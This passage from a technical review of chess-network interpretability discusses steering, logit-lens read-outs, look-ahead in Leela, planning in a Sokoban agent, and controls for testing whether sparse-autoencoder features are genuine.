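The pawn feature does at least as much to support the rival moves as it does to hold back the checkmate. The checkmate's probability rose to 90.6%, but it would have reached about 64% if only the checkmate's score had changed, and about 72% if only the other two scores had changed.

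A list of score changes describes one position, while a label should cover many. One way to get a label is to measure what the favoured moves do to a known concept. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, define the preference for a concept c as

sum over moves m of p(m) × (c after the move − c before it)

This method has been applied to whole layers, but it also works for a single feature. Suppose move A improves king safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn, move B worsens it by 10 and move C leaves it unchanged. The preference before steering is 0.67 × 20 − 0.24 × 10 = 11.0, and afterwards it is 0.35 × 20 − 0.57 × 10 = 1.3. If steering had a similar effect in thousands of positions, "favours moves that give up king safety" would be a reasonable label to test on new positions. This step brings back human concepts, since someone has to supply c.

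### Reading a move out of a middle layer

The policy head normally receives the last layer's activation. The logit lens feeds it an earlier activation instead, which shows the moves the network would favour if its computation stopped there. This would be simple in AlphaZero, because a block that adds zero leaves the activation unchanged.

Leela's transformers need more care because they rescale the activation after each step. In a 15-layer Leela network older than BT4, Sandmann and colleagues set the outputs of all later attention and feed-forward parts to zero but kept the rescaling. They played the read-outs from different depths against one another.

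| Read-out after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Playing strength barely improves between layers 5 and 10, then rises by more than 1,100 points over the last few layers. The middle layers' ranking of moves is almost uncorrelated with the final ranking. The probabilities are about equally spread out at every depth, so the late layers reorder the moves rather than just raising the probability of the move already ranked first. This fits the AlphaZero team's suggestion that late blocks select moves, although Leela's architecture is different.

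A weak read-out, like a low probe score, does not show that a layer lacks useful information, because the policy head was trained only on the last layer's activations. The read-out also describes a whole layer, so measuring a single feature this way would mean comparing the read-outs with and without it.

### Calculating an effect from the weights

If a head were linear, a feature's direct contribution to a move's score would have the same form as its contribution to a later feature:

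contribution to move a = strength × (v · u_a)

where v is the direction the feature writes along and u_a contains the head's weights for move a. Suppose v = (1, 2), and the weights for moves A, B and C are (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1). A strength of 0.5 then contributes −0.5, +1 and 0, exactly the score changes in the example above.

Leela's policy head is nonlinear. According to the appendix of *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, small networks process each square twice, once as a possible starting square and once as a possible destination. To score a move, the head multiplies the results for its two squares entry by entry and adds up the products. A feature on d3 can therefore affect moves from d3 differently from moves to d3. The size of the effect also depends on the activation at the other square, so the weights alone don't give a single number for the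 feature's effect. One can calculate the slope of each score at the actual activation, but this is accurate only for small changes.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) applied the weight calculation to sparse autoencoders trained on language models, whose outputs are scores for words or parts of words (tokens). The paper measured each feature's alignment with the input tokens that activate it and, separately, with the output tokens it promotes. It then counted the features whose ten most strongly aligned tokens formed a coherent group, such as different spellings of "trust".

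In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early features promoted a coherent group of output tokens, but more than half did at the last layer. Alignment with input tokens fell with depth and was negligible after the first third of the network. This is direct evidence that late features can be easier to describe by their outputs. The pattern does not hold for every architecture. The Gemma-2 models use the same token vectors for input and output, and in these models both measures were high at the two ends of the network and lower in the middle.

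Liu and Deng checked the calculation by setting features to zero. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparison feature did. The comparison features were active at the same place and wrote vectors of the same length, so the size of the edit does not explain the difference.

Some features promoted no coherent group of tokens but strongly affected the next layer's attention patterns. In chess, a feature like this might carry information about a bishop to another square without directly raising any move's score. The calculation from v to the policy head would miss this effect. This matters less after the last layer, because no attention follows. Liu and Deng did not study chess networks, so the share of Leela's late features with a clear direct effect on moves is unknown.

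### The square of a future move

Some features may represent a future position. If White plans a knight sacrifice followed by a rook move to h4, a feature's activity on h4 may represent the rook's later arrival. A program that labels h4 only by the pieces that currently occupy or attack it would miss this.

Jenner and colleagues looked for such information in the Leela network that Sandmann and colleagues later used. Jenner's team started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning line, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a much smaller network did not. They count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the first player's second turn. In their running example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with the rook on h4.

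Each puzzle was paired with a second position, made by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. The change had to reduce Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% while affecting the small network's output as little as possible. This made it more likely that the difference depended on tactics the small network could not detect. Activations from the altered position were then patched into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

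The effect is the reduction in the log odds of the winning move, log(p/(1 − p)). In layer 10, patching the third move's target square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, the largest effect of any square averaged only 0.55, even though taking the largest of 61 effects biases this figure upward. The altered square mattered most in early layers, the third move's target in middle layers, and the first move's target in late layers.

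An attention head in layer 12 seems to carry part of this information from the third move's target to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

These results are good evidence that Leela uses information about its own future moves in some positions. They are weaker evidence of how often it does so, because Jenner and colleagues selected difficult puzzles with forced lines. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The team also did not test whether Leela compares several lines.

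### What the follow-up changed

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorted puzzles by which moves share a target square. The layer 12 head mattered most when the first two moves landed on one square and the third on another. When all three landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. The head also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in longer lines that did not. The original finding holds, but it is better described as several mechanisms for particular kinds of position than as one general procedure.

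Cruz extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's target had a clear effect in some groups of puzzles and almost none in others. Probes for the seventh move had low accuracy, though higher than probes on a random network. "Seven moves ahead" counts both players' moves, so it means the player's fourth turn, and the evidence for look-ahead to that turn is much weaker than for the second turn.

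To study alternative lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where Leela gave the first move of each line a probability of about one half. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This suggests that Leela uses the continuations of both lines to choose between them. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

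### Plans in a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case that an agent plans. The agent learned Sokoban without a world model, which is a separate component that predicts how the board will change. Like the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed, it has three recurrent layers.

The team tested two concepts for every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each concept has five values, the four directions and "never". The correct label depends on what the agent does later in the game, so nobody can compute it from the present board. Linear probes predicted both concepts much better from the agent's activations on that square than from the raw board.

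Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. To make the agent take the long route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the correct direction to the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
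|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes were about equally accurate in all three layers, but edits to the box's route worked best in the last one. Probe accuracy also failed to predict where editing would work best in Davis and colleagues' chess model. The team made the 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting only 25 designs, so the levels are less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

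The decoded plans also predicted the agent's later behaviour more accurately when the team made it wait five steps before acting. Checkpoints with better probe scores tended to solve more additional levels when given this time. That correlation alone could reflect general progress during training, but together with the interventions it makes planning a convincing explanation.

In the Leela studies and this one, researchers started from concepts they had in mind rather than discovering them without supervision. Jenner and colleagues chose to examine the squares of future moves, Cruz extended their hypothesis, and Bush and colleagues chose both Sokoban concepts before training a probe. Their results show what unsupervised methods should be able to find.

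A sparse autoencoder trained on layer 10 of this Leela network, for example, ought to contain features that predict a piece's arrival on a square two turns later. To pass the test, a feature should predict the arrival better than whether the piece can currently reach that square does. Lin and colleagues report that one of their BT4 pathways recovers look-ahead, but this result comes from a single position, and they already knew what to look for. In Sokoban, the path channels that Taufeeque and colleagues identified correspond closely to planned box pushes, so the network's own units fit the hypothesis well there.

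### When the last layers reject the right move

A feature can support the winning move in a middle layer without affecting the final choice. Sandmann and colleagues found what they call forgotten puzzles, where an intermediate read-out gives the solution but the full network does not. With 15 layers, some correct read-outs must be lucky guesses. But in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still preferred the solution just before its final feed-forward part, so a lucky guess in an early layer cannot explain these cases.

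The look-ahead tests gave similar results on forgotten puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Leela apparently represents the winning continuation in many of these positions but plays a different move. Most of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move.

Sandmann and colleagues propose that the late layers have a learned preference for safe play. They tested this by steering the network to place less weight on the opponent's threats. Steering at layer 13 raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to about 92.4% in a general set of 10,000 and recovered 71.7% of a separate set of forgotten puzzles. Steering with random vectors had much less effect.

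However, the same intervention also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. It may therefore make Leela more aggressive in general, which helps with puzzles because many solutions are sacrifices. Judging by the reported numbers, only about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten, and these make up just over half of the 519 newly solved ones. The intervention also caused 129 puzzles to go from solved to unsolved. The result supports a late preference for safety, but it doesn't show that removing an override is the whole explanation.

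The training objective doesn't seem to be the cause. When the team ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, the resulting training target put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. A preference for safe moves may work well in most training games but fail in these unusual positions.

BT4's missed checkmate could be another case. Reading out its moves layer by layer would show whether the checkmate was ever the preferred move.

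### Unnatural activations and hidden effects

Steering can push an activation outside the range the network normally produces, and the response may then reveal little about normal play. At layer 13, Sandmann and colleagues got their best result by adding a vector half as long as an average activation. In the Sokoban experiment, random vectors used as a control sent the agent along the intended route about 30% of the time, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route makes the agent avoid it. Without this control, a meaningless vector could have looked moderately successful.

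Steering a feature at several strengths helps, because an effect that appears at low strength and grows steadily is more believable than one that appears only at an extreme strength. For ten influential features in the position with the missed checkmate, Lin and colleagues found an average absolute correlation of 0.96 between steering strength and policy output. Another check is to compare the steered activation with activations from real positions and discard edits that have no close match.

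Removing a feature can also understate its importance. Suppose two features each have strength 1, and the network adds their sum, capped at 1, to a move's score. Removing either feature leaves the score unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 1. Someone who tested only one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. BT4's three bishop features may overlap in a similar way.

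Removing a feature can also change what later layers compute. If a feature directly adds 1 to a score, based on the weights, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.3, then changes in the later layers must have made up the other 0.7. Comparing a feature's direct contribution with the effect of ablating it can therefore reveal compensation that neither measurement would reveal alone. Testing related features together is also useful, though the number of possible groups quickly becomes unmanageable.

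A missing effect is hard to interpret. Cruz's probes could decode the opponent's moves, the second and fourth, but patching their target squares had no clear effect when those squares differed from the player's own targets. The information may be spread over several components, or Leela may not use it. Another possibility, suggested by Jenner and colleagues, is that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move any worse. The position might then look better than it is, which could raise the value estimate without changing the preferred move. Patching experiments that record only moves cannot detect such a change in value.

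### Effects on the value alone

A feature can affect the value head's output without affecting the choice of move. Being a rook down makes a loss more likely, but it may not change which move is best. If removing a feature raised v from −0.6 to −0.2 and added 0.3 to every move's score, all the move probabilities would stay the same.

BT4's last layer has features that look like this. Lin and colleagues describe one that is active across the chessboard when the predicted value is below −0.8, with a precision of 83.1% and a recall of 77.7%. These figures measure how closely the feature's activity matches that condition, not whether removing the feature would change the value. The researchers rank features in their pathways by their effect on a move's probability, so a feature that affected only the value would not appear there.

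A feature can also change the predicted outcomes without changing the expected result. The older Leela network's value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. If a feature changed these from (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the expected result would still be +0.2, even though a draw had become three times as likely. Describing such a feature's effect requires all three probabilities.

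The policy and value heads can also rank moves differently. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela again on the positions after the correct move and after the policy head's top move. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move. This shows that the value head can rate the better position higher when the network is given each position as input, but not that the original activation already contained that evaluation.

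## Testing whether a discovered feature belongs to the network

Tracing a feature's causes and effects is worthwhile only if the feature is part of how the network works. Matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders return features from any activations, even those of a network that has learned nothing. A feature may therefore come from the board, the fit's random starting values, or the chosen size of the dictionary. Researchers can check by changing one thing at a time and looking for the feature again.

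Most of the evidence comes from language models, so the numbers below may not apply to chess even where the reasoning does.

### An untrained network

The simplest control is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with the same design but random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues as evidence that SAEs find features even in randomly initialised transformers. This can happen because the inputs still have structure. A chess network with random weights receives real positions, and its residual connections carry much of the board forward, so an SAE could find a feature for white pawns even though the network has learned nothing.

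A feature fails this control if the untrained network has a feature that fits the same description about as well. The trained network may still use the feature, but finding it is not evidence that the network learned it.

Karvonen and colleagues' chess SAEs passed this control easily, but the network they studied received games as text and had to learn to work out where the pieces were. AlphaZero and Leela receive the board directly, so an untrained copy of either should do better than an untrained copy of the text-based network. Researchers therefore need to repeat the control on AlphaZero and Leela.

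### Random and frozen dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) random instead. They used layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B and gave the SAE 73,728 features, with about 160 active at a time. They tested three versions. The frozen-decoder version fixes the features' directions at random values. The frozen-encoder version randomly fixes what each feature responds to, apart from its threshold. The soft-frozen-decoder version lets each direction move a little from its random starting point, but keeps the cosine similarity between the two at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

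One test measured how well the single best feature classified texts by attributes such as sentiment or profession, where guessing scores 0.5. Another measured whether editing features could change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. The results are averages over three seeds for one type of sparse autoencoder (SAE).

| SAE | Explained variance | Classification with one feature | Editing facts |
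|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In a further test, one language model described each feature, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

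No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything, so Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their main comparison uses the frozen decoder for classification and the soft-frozen one for editing. Across two language models and several layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing.

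The soft-frozen decoder's directions are also only partly random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point w can be 0.8w + 0.6u, where u is any direction perpendicular to w. It can therefore have a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in this layer. The frozen decoder is a cleaner test of random directions, and it did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Its encoder still learns, though, so a feature with a random direction may respond to a real concept.

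An SAE with largely random parts can get most of the way to a good score, so a good score alone is weak evidence that any particular feature belongs to the network.

Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with artificial data. They built the data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs that could each learn exactly 3,200 features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three types only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. If chess SAEs behave the same way, they will tend to miss rare tactical patterns, including some that decide games.

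A feature fails the frozen-dictionary control if a feature in a frozen SAE does as well on the same test. The comparison has to include a search for the frozen SAE's best feature, because a large dictionary can contain a passing feature by chance. If each random feature has a one in a thousand chance of passing, there is an 87% chance that a dictionary of 2,048 contains at least one that passes.

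Xiao and Wilson ran a comparison of this kind on game-playing policies, selecting good directions from random dictionaries in the same way as from learned ones. In Goofspiel, a bidding card game, the learned directions steered the policy less than the strongest random control did, although SAEs of the same kind had reconstructed about 86% of the variance in the policies' action scores. In a bargaining game, the learned directions did much better, with nearly as much effect as steering the scores directly. So the problem occurs outside language models too, but not in every game.

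In all 18 settings Xiao and Wilson tried, the best single raw coordinate of a language model's final representation detected labels better on average than the best SAE features. A chess study should likewise compare its feature with the network's own channels.

Random dictionaries may be a stronger baseline in chess networks than in language models, because chess networks have fewer dimensions. Among 2,048 random directions in AlphaZero's 256 channels, the closest to any given feature would have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with it. For Gemma, with its 73,728 features, the figure is about 0.09.

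### A second run of the SAE

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights. The features come in no particular order, so comparing the SAEs requires pairing their features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose one SAE has features A and B, and the other has X and Y. A has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with X and 0.8 with Y, while B has 0.85 with X and 0.1 with Y. The algorithm pairs A with Y and B with X, because their similarities total 1.65, compared with 1.0 for the other pairing.

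Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 features each, trained on the same layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their features. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

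Unshared features were harder to describe on average, but some had clear descriptions, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A second run might therefore miss a feature even if a chess player can name it.

Low overlap can also result from too little training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs with a reference trained on activations from 500 million tokens. In one configuration, 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller token counts, so stopping training when it levelled off would have been too early for reproducible features. More data alone does not guarantee agreement, though. Their mathematical result also requires that all the best solutions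 contain the same features and that training reaches one of them.

A feature with no counterpart in several well-trained runs is probably not a distinct unit of the network, but the information it carries may still be real. Suppose one SAE describes a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses (0.64, 0.77) and (−0.77, 0.64). Each matched pair has a cosine of 0.64, so neither feature counts as shared, yet both SAEs cover the same plane. According to Ghosh and colleagues, work by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests that this is common. In that work, the features that changed with the seed contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and they lay in small groups of dimensions that did reproduce. When a feature lies in such a plane, the researcher should describe the plane rather than one direction in it.

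Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a feature belongs to the network either. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always occur together, so every seed might return the same mixture of them.

Dependence on the seed should carry over to chess, because it comes from the many local optima in the SAE's loss rather than from language. Matrix factorisation has a similar problem, since several sets of factors can fit equally well. The percentages need measuring again for chess networks. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds in smaller dictionaries, which chess researchers often use, so overlap might be higher in their work. They also found more overlap in SAEs with an L1 penalty than in TopK ones, and less in the last layer than in the middle ones, which is a problem for studying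 late features.

### Another dictionary size

The researcher chooses the number of features, so a feature that appears for only one choice of that number is suspect. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature splits into smaller ones).

In one test of completeness, researchers transferred features between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768 features. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding one of the unmatched features to the smaller SAE usually reduced its reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE had missed something.

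Larger dictionaries can instead merge features that the network represents separately. Suppose a chess network represents six kinds of piece and, independently, whether a piece is attacked, defended or neither. Nine features could describe this, with two active on each occupied square. A larger SAE could learn 18 combinations, such as "attacked knight", with only one active on each occupied square. The sparsity penalty favours the combinations because fewer features are active at a time.

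Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. It rebuilt 49,152 directions from 2,304 components, using about four for each. A feature for Albert Einstein decomposed into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's components picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

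This is good evidence that many features have recognisable parts, but weaker evidence that those parts make up the whole feature. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The Einstein feature could also lie close to the one for scientists because the network represents related things with similar directions, even if neither feature is built from the other.

A feature fails this control if it disappears or merges with unrelated features when the dictionary's size changes moderately. Splitting is less damaging because the broader label can remain accurate, as when "attack on the king" splits into attacks by queens and attacks by rooks. The incentive to combine features should exist in chess too, but finding the dictionary size at which a particular chess feature splits requires an experiment.

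### A second network

Unlike the other controls, training another network from scratch tests whether chess requires a feature. If the feature is absent from a new network that plays equally well, that is evidence that chess doesn't require it, but the original network may still use it.

To compare features from two networks, researchers can run both networks on the same positions and look for features that are active on the same squares. They cannot compare the directions themselves, because channel 17 in one network has no connection with channel 17 in the other. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels in four further networks. This gives some reason to hope that features recur across chess networks too, but features in the late layers of those networks need their own test.

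### Are the benchmarks good enough?

All these comparisons need a reliable score. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard test suite for language-model SAEs. The checks included scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds and tracking each score during training.

Two measures did badly. Both estimate how selectively one can remove a concept by deleting features. In some settings, both scores got worse as the SAE trained, which, taken literally, would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The standard deviation of one measure between repeated runs was 23% of its average score at a common setting.

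The other measures were more consistent but often failed to separate similar sparse autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of one design, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the variants by more than chance would explain, and 4 of those 7 measured only reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant scored best with each seed.

For classification with a single feature, Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The fully trained SAE in the table above beat the frozen decoder by 0.029, which is below that threshold. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three seeds, so they could detect somewhat smaller differences, but the benchmark may still not be sensitive enough to show the benefit of training. They describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict against SAEs.

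A chess benchmark can use exact labels, but its scores can still vary with the seed, so it needs the same checks. It should probably also cover many concepts, because the most reliable measure in Chanin's audit used 113 datasets, while the older version used 5.

### Controlling false discoveries

Someone who tests thousands of features against a label will find some that match by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) addressed this with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but contains no extra information about the label. If a real feature predicts the label no better than its knockoff, there is little reason to think the feature and the label are connected.

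Enkhbayar took the 512 most active SAE features from one layer of Pythia-70M and fitted a single model to predict the sentiment of 4,096 sentences from the features and their knockoffs. Each feature's score is

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

For a feature unrelated to the label, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of very negative scores therefore estimates how many very positive ones are flukes. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below q, the method selects features with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

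(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q = 0.1, this selected 129 features, so at most 11 can have had scores at or below −t.

The 10% limit is an average over many repetitions of the procedure, so more than 10% of these 129 features could be false discoveries. The method doesn't limit how many relevant features it misses, so Enkhbayar's inference that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal doesn't follow. A greater concern is that the study generated the knockoffs as if the features were Gaussian, although most SAE features are zero most of the time. The study also used only one seed and reports accuracy only on its training data.

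Chess researchers could use Stockfish's labels, or the network's own choice of move, and take one position per game so that the examples are independent. To check the Gaussian approximation, they could construct a label from 20 known features and count how many other features the method selects. But knockoffs test association, not whether the network uses a feature. They also can't certify a feature on its own. Because of the 1 in the formula, a 10% limit requires selecting at least ten features, even if no score is negative.

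### Does a feature have to be unique?

One reply to these results is that several dictionaries can describe the same network correctly. One chess commentator might describe a position as an attack on the king, another might list a queen on h5, a bishop aimed at h7 and a missing defender, and both would be right. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a useful decomposition rather than a list of what the network "truly" uses.

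This is a good defence of features that people use for prediction or control. Removing Hilton and colleagues' buzzsaw factor made an agent run into buzzsaws, and that result would still hold even if another factorisation divided the layer differently. Tests of usefulness still need a random baseline, as the Goofspiel result shows.

The reply doesn't help with claims about completeness, the number of features in a network, or novelty. If a late-layer feature has no human name in one dictionary but splits into a pin and a weak back rank in another, it is poor evidence that the network has a concept unknown to chess players. The unexplained factors in AlphaZero need to be checked for such splits before anyone treats them as new ideas.

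### A procedure for one late feature

Suppose a feature in the last block of a Leela network seems to mark rooks whose retreat is the best defence. The following order leaves the more demanding steps until later.

1. **Test the description on new positions.** Write a program that labels such retreats, and score the feature on games that nobody used to find or name it. A good score shows that the description works beyond the original examples. The feature may still be detecting something that tends to accompany these retreats.

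2. **Repeat the search in an untrained network and among the trained network's own channels.** If the untrained network does as well, the feature is no evidence of learning. If a single channel does as well, the SAE has added little. Beating both shows that training shaped the pattern and that the SAE made it easier to find, but not that the pattern is a single unit.

3. **Search frozen dictionaries of the same size.** Take the best feature from each and repeat the scoring with several seeds. A clear win for the original feature means that luck in a large search is an unlikely explanation. It does not show that Leela uses the feature.

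4. **Retrain the SAE from several random starts.** First add data until the overlap between runs stops rising. If the feature recurs, it doesn't depend on one lucky start, though every run could be merging the same two concepts. If it doesn't recur, check whether the runs cover the same small group of dimensions before discarding it.

5. **Halve and double the dictionary.** A feature that survives is a reasonable unit over that range of sizes. This can't prove that it is atomic. If it splits, test whether the parts favour different moves, in which case the original label was too broad.

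6. **Remove the feature and run the rest of Leela.** Compare the changes in move scores and value with those from removing equally large components along random directions at the same squares. A larger and more specific effect on rook retreats is good evidence that Leela uses this direction in these positions. A weak effect is inconclusive, because another feature may carry the same information.

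7. **Look for the feature in a second network trained from scratch.** Match features by the positions and squares where they are active. If the feature reappears, the game or the training method probably encourages it. If it doesn't, the evidence about the original network still stands, but any claim about chess networks in general has to wait for more of them.

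## What counts as a satisfactory explanation of a feature

A late feature that recurs across training runs, outperforms random directions and affects play still needs an explanation. The label "rooks whose retreat is the best defence" might correctly predict when the feature is active but be wrong about how the network computes it or how it affects the move scores. An explanation could be judged by at least six criteria, and a label can meet some without meeting the others.

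| Requirement | What it means | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The description picks out the squares where the feature is active, including weakly active ones | Compare predicted and actual activity on new positions |
| Response | Making the description true or false changes the feature to match | Edit positions and record the feature |
| Computation | The description identifies the earlier results that the network combines, and how | Alter those results and check each step |
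| Effect | The description covers the feature's influence on the moves and the value | Remove, patch or steer the feature |
| Brevity | The description is shorter than a list of cases | Compare its length, plus a list of its errors, with the full list |
| Usability | A person can apply it to new positions | Compare people who have the description with people who have a wrong one |

### When is the feature active?

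Suppose someone describes a feature as "squares where White can win a piece". Across 100 positions, the description predicts activity on 200 of the 6,400 squares. The feature is active on 150 squares, including 120 of the 200 predicted.

precision = 120/200 = 0.60

recall = 120/150 = 0.80

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.80 / (0.60 + 0.80) = 0.69

The description gives 80 false alarms and misses 30 active squares. Its predictions are correct for 98.3% of all squares, but always predicting that the feature is inactive would be correct for 97.7%.

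These figures measure how well the description detects the feature. Karvonen and colleagues measured how well a feature detects a fact about the board, which swaps precision and recall. The same case would then have a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.60, with the same F1.

People usually name a feature by looking at examples where it is strongly active. Suppose a label fits the 20 squares where the feature is strongest, but misses 30 where it is weaker and wrongly includes 80 where it is inactive. The label looks perfect if only the top 20 are checked. A fair test therefore needs squares with weak, medium and strong activity, as well as squares where the feature is inactive.

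Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often language-model features show the kind of failure seen in the false alarms. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to the ones that activate it. This corresponds to the 0.60 above, but their method needs no written description, so a badly worded label can't lower the score. For each feature, they collected 15 activating texts, had a language model write ten more like them, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature.

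Tian and colleagues tested an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 had 0.2 or less. They conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but 82 is only 6% of the group. The share among all features could be quite different, because they first excluded the 79% of features that were rare or that stopped responding when their own examples were shortened. Each sensitivity score is also based on only ten texts, so a measured sensitivity of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.16.

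Bad imitations don't explain most of the failures. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a narrower one covers the case. For example, a mathematics feature may be inactive on texts about algebra if algebra has its own feature. If this happens in a chess network, a feature labelled "pins" might stay inactive when a queen is pinned. Removing it to test whether the network uses pins would then leave the information about pinned queens in place.

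### Decision trees as descriptions

A program can also write the descriptions. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) described features with decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests. The network was a six-layer transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in random games on a 6 × 6 board, a task that requires no strategy.

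Zhang trained transcoders and SAEs on every layer. For each feature, a program built a decision tree from about 700 yes-or-no facts, such as who owns a square, what the last six moves were and which discs the current move flipped. It kept the shallowest tree with an F1 of at least 0.99 or, if it found none, the best one it found with up to ten questions in a row. The table gives the share of features whose tree exceeded each F1 score.

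| Layer | Transcoder, F1 above 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 above 0.90 | SAE, F1 above 0.99 | SAE, F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
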